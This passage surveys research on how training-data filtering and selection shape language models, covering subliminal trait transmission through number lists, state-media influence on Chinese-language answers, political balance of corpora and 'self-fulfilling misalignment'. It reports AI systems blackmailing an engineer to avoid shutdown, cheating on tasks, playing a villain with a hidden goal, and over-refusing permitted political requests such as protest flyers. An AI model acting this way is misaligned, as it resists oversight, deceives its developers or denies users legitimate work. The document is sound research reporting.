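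A filter that screens text by subject cannot catch this, because the training text is just numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the trait is passed on. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal vectors in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats in conversation and, as a side effect, slightly more likely to write certain numbers. A student trained to predict those numbers learns nearly the same shift, and with it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference.

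A teacher's bias affects the numbers it generates in a way that depends on how that particular model represents things, so the student normally has to start as a copy of the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the animal more than any control did, and the typical increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the two started from different random weights and met their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students preferred the animal more than every control did, typically by 0.8 points.

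Reading the lists more carefully would not help a developer much either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with randomly drawn ones, preserving only how often each number had come first in a list. These lists still transmitted between 40% and 92% of the preference in their smallest models, and between 5% and 36% in larger ones.

It is less clear how much this matters for training at scale. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as pretraining does. It also mostly vanished when the opening instruction in the student's prompt differed between training and testing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect was typically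 absent when all the weights could change, though more data made it stronger. Tang and colleagues observed the effect under full training, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

The effect also transmits particular beliefs unreliably. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often came to like related animals, cities or colours more than the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method transmitted even a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to transmit the claim "AI is superior to humans". So there is good evidence that numbers can transmit a liking for owls or cats, but not that they can transmit a fact about virology.

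Some forms of training leave even less for a filter to examine. In the type of distillation that Tang and colleagues tested, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token. The researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal, but the preference still passed to the student. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct passages transmitted the preference about 90% as strongly as training on 20,000. Inspecting the text would reveal nothing, so a developer worried about this would have to check which model supplied the text or the probabilities, and how that model was trained.

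### Passages in a prompt and search results

A model can get the missing information much more simply by reading it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In a "closed-book" version, the model received only the question. In an "open-book" version, it also received the abstract, which contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version. The filter had removed facts about certain viruses but had not affected the general ability to find an answer in a passage.

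Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes a subject, did make models worse at using the abstracts, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. They also argue that search adds little danger when the information is easy to find, because anyone could run the same search without the model. They even see an advantage when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because the company could filter the training data and give only trusted users access to a database on the excluded subject.

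Finding an answer in an abstract is an easy test, though, and does not show that a filtered model could judge whether the abstract was right. A model that knows nothing else about a subject has little to check a passage against. Slocum and colleagues found it easiest to implant false claims where a model's existing knowledge did not contradict them, so a filtered model might be unusually easy to mislead about the excluded subject. If so, a developer who removes a subject lets whoever writes the pages that the search tool returns influence what the model says about it.

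### Training that comes after the filter

Filtering the pretraining corpus does not affect text added later. Post-training examples, updates with recent news and a customer's own documents can all bring an excluded subject back. This can happen by accident, as when Talkie picked up its chatbot style partly from Claude's ratings. To keep a subject out, a developer has to apply the same rule at every stage and to every model that helps with the training.

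Content that returns this way may be less useful to the model than content it learned in pretraining. The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could not combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine a fact learned in fine-tuning with one learned in pretraining. A model that gets back one missing fact can therefore connect it to what it already knows, but if it gets back a whole subject as isolated statements, it may need written reasoning to combine them.

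### Arbitrary facts and conclusions that follow from others

A filter removes statements, but a model can infer many beliefs from other statements. This suggests that filtering should work best on arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the corpus implies, and worst on conclusions that the remaining text supports. For example, if a filter removes every mention of where Hay was born, a model has nothing to infer it from. But if the filter removes only the statement that Russ's wife was born in Showing, a model could still infer it from the statements that Hay is Russ's wife and that Hay was born in Showing.

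The experiments broadly fit this pattern. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored at chance on questions about precise findings that appear in few papers, such as which mutations researchers observed in a particular strain of flu. These findings can't be worked out from general knowledge. By contrast, the identity of City 50337 could be worked out from the distances, and models identified it more often than not.

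City 50337 also shows that no fact is arbitrary in itself. The label was a random number, so nobody could have guessed its meaning from the number alone, but thousands of harmless statements depended on its being Paris. By the formula for the coins, a fact stays hidden from a perfect reasoner only if the remaining documents would be just as likely if the fact were false. To exclude a fact, developers would have to look for everything that depends on it, and the model loses other information with each extra document they remove.

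A model can also fail to reach a conclusion that follows from its corpus. Rathi and Radford's filter left most of biology in place, but the models still could not answer basic medical questions. This may be partly because doctors learned many medical facts by trial, such as which drug works for which disease, and partly because the models were small. Hla's model, trained on pre-1900 text, had the observations about light and metal that it needed but came close to Einstein's idea only once. None of these experiments compared removing arbitrary facts with removing derivable conclusions from the same corpus, so the evidence for the pattern comes from tests that differ in many other ways.

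Balesni and colleagues' models went from chance to mostly correct answers just by writing out their steps, and Greenblatt's results show that strong models are beginning to succeed without writing them out. If this trend holds, filters will be able to keep fewer conclusions from models as reasoning improves. Live search also weakens filtering, because it can supply any fact that someone has published. A filter would then offer lasting protection mainly for details that are unpublished and that a model can't work out.

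However, search only helps if the model uses it. A model trained on reports of the ALS drug Relyvrio's approval, but not of its withdrawal, has no particular reason to check whether doctors can still prescribe it, and better reasoning alone would not reveal the mistake. Removing a conclusion but leaving the evidence for it therefore gives a developer only weak control over what a capable model believes, while removing the evidence on one side can give strong control, unless the model has information about what was left out and adjusts for it.

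## Changing the balance of sources on contested questions

On many contested questions, a corpus contains texts on every side but far more on one side than another. Filtering can cause this imbalance, as can censorship, propaganda or publishers' decisions about who may copy their pages. The model still has information about the minority view, so the importance of the imbalance depends on how much the proportions affect the model's beliefs.

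### The arithmetic of selected evidence

Suppose people have written 1,000 texts about whether a city's new tram line was worth the money. Of these, 600 are favourable and 400 are critical. A quality filter keeps all the favourable texts but removes 80% of the critical ones, perhaps because most of those appeared on badly written blogs. That leaves 600 favourable texts and 80 critical ones, so the critical share falls from 40% to 12%. The general formula is:

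q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(y)s(y)

Here p(x) is the share of texts of type x before filtering, s(x) is the probability that the filter keeps such a text, and q(x) is the share of type x after filtering. The sum runs over all types. For the critical texts, q(x) is 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.12.

Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the proportions in q, because those predict the corpus best. If a prompt begins a comment about the tram line without hinting at the writer's opinion, a well-trained model would continue it critically about 12% of the time instead of 40%. An assistant that has to answer yes or no may give the more common view, which is "yes" with or without the filter. But if 400 texts had been favourable and 600 critical, the same filter would have left 400 favourable and 120 critical, changing that assistant's answer from "no" to "yes". The answer would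 change in this way whenever critical texts outnumbered favourable ones by less than five to one.

A learner who knows s can undo the distortion by giving each remaining text a weight of 1/s. In the example, each of the 80 remaining critical texts would count five times, which gives the original total of 400. A developer could do this by upsampling the critical texts. Upsampling restores the proportions, but it can't recover arguments that appeared only in the 320 missing texts. The method fails where s is zero, because there are no texts left to weight. A learner who knows that a filter removed all criticism can still avoid treating the lack of criticism as agreement, but has to find out about the tram line's faults from another source.

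### Readers who know the selection policy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much a persuader can gain when the audience knows how the persuader selects evidence. In its main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows the method.

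A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that is positive for all the guilty defendants and for three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 60 then test positive, and half of these are innocent. The judge knows this, but a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

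The judge's knowledge still limits what the prosecutor can achieve. Sixty defendants now seem 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 seem certainly innocent, so the judge's average credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, which is the original 30%. For any method of selection that the audience knows, the average works out the same way:

Σ P(report) × P(guilty | report) = P(guilty)

A persuader facing such an audience can influence which cases look suspicious, but cannot make the audience more suspicious overall. Similarly, a reader who knew how the filter had changed the set of texts about the tram line would expect only 12% of them to be critical, and would work out that the original figure was 40%.

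A model starts pretraining without the judge's prior opinion, knowledge of the prosecutor's method or ability to work out what each report implies. If a document in the corpus described the filter, the model would learn to predict it like any other text, and no step in training would use it to reweight the other documents.

A finished model may be more like the judge, because it has probably learned that some governments censor the press and could consider this when reasoning about a report from one of those countries. But warnings that a document was false had little effect in Slocum and colleagues' tests, so models may not make much use of what they know about a source. State media offer a full-scale test of this, because their bias is well known and models have been trained on large amounts of their text.

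### Official language in Chinese training data

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. They trained word embeddings on each one. These are vectors that represent a word by the words it tends to appear with. The two sets of embeddings linked ideas such as democracy and freedom to very different adjectives, and the Baidu Baike set was less favourable to democracy. The difference carried over to programs that used the embeddings to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. But the encyclopedias have different authors, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from censorship.

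Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team that looked for the same problem in language models. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, five of them about China. They gathered about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They call both sets of articles state-coordinated media.

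The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from web crawls. The researchers counted a match when a document shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two assistants reviewed matching pairs near the chosen cut-off. One judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did. About 3.1 million of the corpus's 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. The same method found about a twelfth as many documents that matched Chinese Wikipedia.

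Most of the matching documents contained only some of the official wording, so these figures do not mean that 1.64% of the corpus consists of propaganda articles. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Official phrases have evidently spread across the Chinese web, so a filter that dropped government and news sites would miss most of them.

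Nobody outside the companies knows what is in the corpora of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each and checked whether they completed it almost correctly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, many of which seem to be boilerplate such as copyright notices. The state-media phrases had more possible endings in the corpus than the common ones, so they were not simply easier to guess.

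### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers, because memorising a slogan is different from believing it. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version got government-scripted news. A second got unscripted news from the same state-controlled newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length. A third got ordinary web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media. All versions then received the same instruction training, nearly all of it in English.

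The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also moved the answers in this direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

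The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training documents. It was weaker in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker still in Korean. It also appeared in English. Chinese and Japanese share many tokens, which may help a view learned in one carry over to the other. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative part of the experiment because it suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. But the topics used for matching were broad, such as "business and finance", so the scripted articles may also have covered more flattering events. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. In real pretraining, such articles would be scattered through a much larger corpus, whereas in the experiment the model was trained on them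 last, and later documents probably have more influence on the weights. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

None of the three sets of documents was free of state influence. The ordinary web pages came mostly from people who write under censorship, which may be one reason they also made the model more favourable. The gap between scripted news and web pages therefore measures the effect of the scripts, but not the effect of what Chinese writers left out.

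### One question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in Chinese, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives one of the researchers' examples. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

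In the fourth study, nine assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers had translated both answers into the same language, so the assistants didn't know which language each question had been in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged the answers, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models showed a similar but weaker pattern for questions about Russia and North Korea. The fifth study found the same preference in answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

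These results fit the theory, but post-training could produce them too, if a company trained its assistant differently in the two languages. Chinese writers may also favour their own country for reasons unrelated to the state. The sixth study partly addressed this problem by examining 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Waight and colleagues put 4,941 questions about these countries to four models, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or were slightly more critical in the national language.

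Patriotism alone would not explain this unless people in less free countries also write more patriotically. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive about governments in general. But the result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The researchers say that no single study is decisive and that each result has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

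The researchers expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and dominates the text in a language that is rare in training data. The influence need not involve a government, and a smaller study of countries' vaccination schedules suggested that health authorities influence models in a similar way.

The team ran most of these audits on models from 2023 and 2024, some of which are now obsolete. Messing, one of the researchers, has since described a rerun with current models, covering 38 countries. Answers tended to be more favourable where there was less press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model in the rerun still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was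 the most favourable of nine models in both languages.

The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases. This is weaker evidence than the favourable answers, because the newer models seem to have become better at completing ordinary web text too, and larger models memorise more of everything. The favourable answers show that, after two years of improvement in reasoning, the models still do not discount Chinese sources enough to remove the gap between languages.

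### When independent publishers leave the corpus

State media can come to dominate a corpus without publishing more. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two public training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They counted as state media any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes both the BBC and Russia's RT. They used an existing database to separate outlets whose editorial content a government controls from those that are editorially independent.

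Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets stayed level, which brought the controlled share to about 60%. In late 2024 the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for corpora. By the selection formula, the share would move from 60% to 93% if controlled outlets kept all their pages and independent outlets lost about 89% of theirs. Publishers protecting their work thus produced a stronger selection than the one in the tram example.

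Together, these outlets provide only 0.2 to 0.6% of English pages, and the count excludes private newspapers, so the shift probably matters little for most questions in English. In smaller languages, state media make up much more of the corpus, with shares of 17.8% in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk. Controlled outlets supply nearly 60% of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian, while independent broadcasters supply all of them in Nynorsk.

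An outlet labeled "controlled" may be controlled by a foreign government rather than the government of the place where people speak its language. In 2025 the database reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share in English rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on using the 2025 labels.

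Selection also affects what a model finds when it searches. Li and colleagues gave four models relevant state media articles and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model received, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. When the researchers supplied articles from all the countries involved, the models' answers became more consistent across languages but no more accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia.

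### The political balance of English corpora

State media are an extreme case, since most political text in an English corpus comes from newspapers, blogs and campaign groups that nobody coordinates. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining corpora, 3.1 to 4.5% of documents leaned left and 1.4 to 2.2% leaned right, so each corpus had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The post-training data for OLMo 3 contained less political text, but it had 4.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in one set and 6.3 in the other.

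The researchers then compared the stances in the training data with those in the models' answers on eight issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. They tested each model on 239 statements from websites that help Europeans decide how to vote, presenting each statement in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording. On average, the correlation between the stances in a model's training data and those in its answers was 0.88. For example, a model trained on text that mostly supports generous welfare tended to give answers that support it too.

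This is weaker evidence for the influence of data than the figure suggests. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the stances in the four pretraining corpora were nearly identical (average correlation 0.96), so a model would match another model's corpus about as well as its own. To show that the balance of a corpus causes a model's views, researchers would have to change the balance and train again, which Ceron and colleagues say they did not do.

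They conclude that different ways of cleaning a corpus seem to leave its political direction unchanged. The less heavily filtered corpora differed from the others mainly in the strength of their political leaning on foreign policy and free markets. Gururangan and colleagues' study of high school newspapers had suggested that a quality filter would favour the views of some places over others. Both results can hold, because all four corpora consist mostly of English text that someone has selected for quality, and comparing these corpora would not reveal a bias that all the filters share.

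It is also unclear what a fair balance would be. The formula compares a filtered corpus with the texts that existed before filtering, which already overrepresent people who write a lot online. A developer could instead aim to match the views of the public or of experts, but these would give different targets. Evidence provides a standard for some claims about the tram line, such as how many passengers it carries, regardless of how many people hold each view, but there is no such standard for whether the money would have been better spent on schools. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their data contains, and do not recommend equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

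### Why an answer does not reveal its cause

Governments, users and journalists usually see only a model's answers, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how uncertain it is to infer the training data from them. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies, including one of Meta's. It asked them in English, from an address in Australia, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five places were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

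On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the others, but the rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

At least three explanations are possible. Texts about the Thai king often mention prison sentences for insulting him, so a model could learn to connect such requests with danger. Post-training that teaches a model not to put people at risk could have the same effect even if the corpus were balanced. A company may also have decided to avoid trouble with particular governments. The Oversight Board does not choose between these explanations, but it suspects that weak tendencies come from training data and consistent ones from later training.

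The models' own explanations do not reliably show why they respond as they do. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once claiming that it could not criticise any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, which do not apply in Australia.

Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A rule about obeying local law could not produce this result, but the model could have learned to associate Taiwan with sensitive questions about China. It might have learned that association in pretraining or later.

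The refusals look more like caution than approval of these governments. When Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it always answered no, usually citing human rights. Across all the models, 57% of answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. In the terms used earlier for the drug Relyvrio, such a model has the belief but does not act on it when asked for a flyer.

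Researchers could separate these causes by holding one stage of training fixed and changing the other. Ceron and colleagues came close to this with OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, and found that the model's stances mostly pointed the same way before and after post-training. Waight and colleagues varied the pretraining documents and kept the post-training the same. When they also translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. Post-training can partly hide an effect of the corpus, so balanced answers in an audit do not prove that the data was balanced. For most commercial models, only the company has the earlier versions needed for this comparison.

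### Censorship, flooding and a developer's own selection

A corpus can become one-sided in several ways that look the same in the finished data. In the tram example, a censor reduces the critical share to 12% by removing 320 texts. Someone who cannot remove anything could get the same result by publishing 2,400 more favourable texts, since 3,000 to 400 is the same ratio as 600 to 80. A developer could filter out critical texts or upsample the favourable ones to five times their number. A model trained only to match the proportions would learn much the same balance of views in every case. The cases differ in who can undo the result and whether anyone intended to influence a model.

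**Censorship before data collection.** Censors keep text from ever reaching a crawler by deleting it or frightening people out of writing it. The developer never sees what is missing, so cannot work out s. Where s is zero, a model can learn the missing view only from text in another language, and Waight and colleagues' results suggest that views carry over between languages only partly. Censors normally have human readers in mind, so in Alston's terms their effect on a model is indirect influence, even if it is as regular as the pattern across 37 countries suggests.

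Flooding the web with texts on one side of a question leaves the opposing texts in place, so a developer who recognises the added texts can remove them or give them less weight. Removing exact copies also helps. It forces whoever is behind the flood to vary the wording, but language models have made that easy. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. If it did that too, the 118 million state media articles that Li and colleagues found would shrink to 58 million.

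A government that published pages to make models believe something would be attempting long-range control. ABC News reports that Waight and colleagues found no evidence of governments doing this on purpose, but the researchers warn that their results give governments a reason to start. Their experiment used 6,400 articles, a small number for a state news agency. In a full corpus, those articles would compete with far more text supporting the opposing view, so the experiment does not show how many a government would need to publish.

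**Selection by the developer.** A developer chooses s, so it can measure the effect, publish the rule or reverse it. It also has the best chance of producing a particular belief, because it can remove one side completely and check the result before release. Some selection by developers is meant to correct the other kinds, as when the makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered out propaganda. Governments have also begun to set rules about political content in models. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes the US Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions.

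In practice these selections happen in sequence, and their effects multiply. Suppose that half of the critical texts about the tram line survive a censor, half of the sites that carry them allow crawlers, and a quality filter keeps 80% of what remains. If the steps are independent, the share that reaches the model is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, the same as in the original example. The developer's filter removed the smallest share of the three, and it may look harmless in an audit that compares the corpus only with the crawl it came from.

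## Filtering what a model reads about AI

A corpus also contains much writing about AI, from films in which machines kill their makers to research papers on how a chatbot might deceive the company that runs it. Because the model is itself an AI system, and post-training teaches it to answer as one, what it learns from this writing could affect how it acts as well as what it says about AI. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argues that a model trained to predict texts in which powerful AI has bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, with "misaligned" meaning that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, has also called the problem "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

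### From characters in the corpus to the assistant

To predict the next line of a novel, a model needs some idea of what each character wants, and to predict a web forum it needs the same for the people arguing there. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these learned characters personas. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with that character. In the simplest version of the account, post-training works like an update on evidence:

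P(persona | answers) ∝ P(persona) × P(answers | persona)

Here P(persona) is the probability, after pretraining, that a given character is the one speaking, and P(answers | persona) is the probability that this character would give the answers used in post-training. Suppose those answers include computer code with security flaws that nobody asked for. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so malicious characters become more probable, and the model may start giving harmful answers about other things. If the user had asked for flawed code, the same answers would be evidence only of obedience. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why harmful behaviour spreads in the first case but not the second.

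The formula also suggests that the corpus should matter most for behavior in situations that post-training doesn't cover. If pretraining makes a loyal AI twice as probable as one that is loyal until someone tries to switch it off, post-training on ordinary conversations would leave the odds at two to one, because both AIs would give the same answers. Only examples in which someone tries to switch the AI off could change the odds.

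Many of the AI characters in the corpus are villains, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Claude's post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips. But because the opening words invited a villain, the result shows only that the model could play one when prompted.

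Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat post-training purely as an update on evidence, and they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one test, a user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin came up heads and one it disliked if it came up tails. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many variants of the test, the version from before post-training usually rated the two about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text written as the user. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, might also produce aims that belong to no character in the corpus, and removing stories would not prevent those.

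### Training with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly better text. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. Some terms excluded a document by themselves, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language model". Others counted only in pairs, such as "robot" with "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents they had kept.

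To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current AI's goals.

For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other models then wrote about 15 million documents, such as news reports, research papers, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI behaves well in roughly half of them and badly in the rest. The good examples made up about 1% of one model's training text, and the bad examples made up about 1% of another's. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether any effect carries over to new situations.

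The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. After post-training, the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
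| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted through post-training. Filtering alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31% on the article questions, but more than half of that difference disappeared in post-training. In models also trained on the good examples, filtering lowered the rate by at most five percentage points before post-training and at most two afterwards.

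The filter's effect is also hard to interpret, because part of the improvement may come from the filtered model responding more to the content of the options. With two options, guessing gives 50%, so at 45% the unfiltered model had hardly any preference for either action. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would also score 50%. The unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose by position.

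The filter also removed much more than stories about bad AI. Tice and colleagues wrote the blocklist to catch every one of 230 labelled examples, even if it also caught many harmless documents. Much of what it flagged concerned science, software, ecology or the military, and it also flagged a podcast transcript that advertised a course on networking. They did not train a model with a similar amount of unrelated text removed, which would have shown how much of the effect came from removing the text about AI.

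On a separate personality test, the filtered model gave more psychopathic and narcissistic answers than the unfiltered one, and its answers were closer to random. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Filtering may have left the model with no expectation about AI rather than a better one.

Before post-training, the model trained on bad examples did worse than the unfiltered model on the article questions, but afterwards it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. The researchers suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. This happened only when the bad examples were spread over the whole of pretraining. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time before post-training, and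 42% and 43% afterwards. Because pretraining is expensive, they trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. Still, the results don't support a simple rule that reading about bad AI makes a model bad.

### Larger models and more realistic tests

The first attempt to repeat these results on a larger model only partly succeeded. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents. They then gave the copies standard reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, the copy trained on good examples again did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst, but the gaps were smaller.

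The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. On five of seven tests based on conversations, the two copies scored about the same. The copy with good examples was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the copy with bad examples did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both copies did at least as well on every conversation test as a model trained on no such documents. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, neither copy differed significantly from that model on average. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may help by making the subject more prominent, whichever way the AI in them behaves. If so, filtering out accounts of misbehaviour could remove useful documents. The experiment only added documents, so it did not test filtering directly.

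Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) obtained a clearer benefit in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Post-training had mostly covered ordinary conversations, not tasks in which the model uses software tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story, as the persona account would predict. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

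Training a model further on two kinds of text, without changing the pretraining corpus, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. One kind discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The other was stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which involved blackmail. This is better evidence of a general change than the two-option questions, because the model had to act in a long scenario that did not resemble its training documents.

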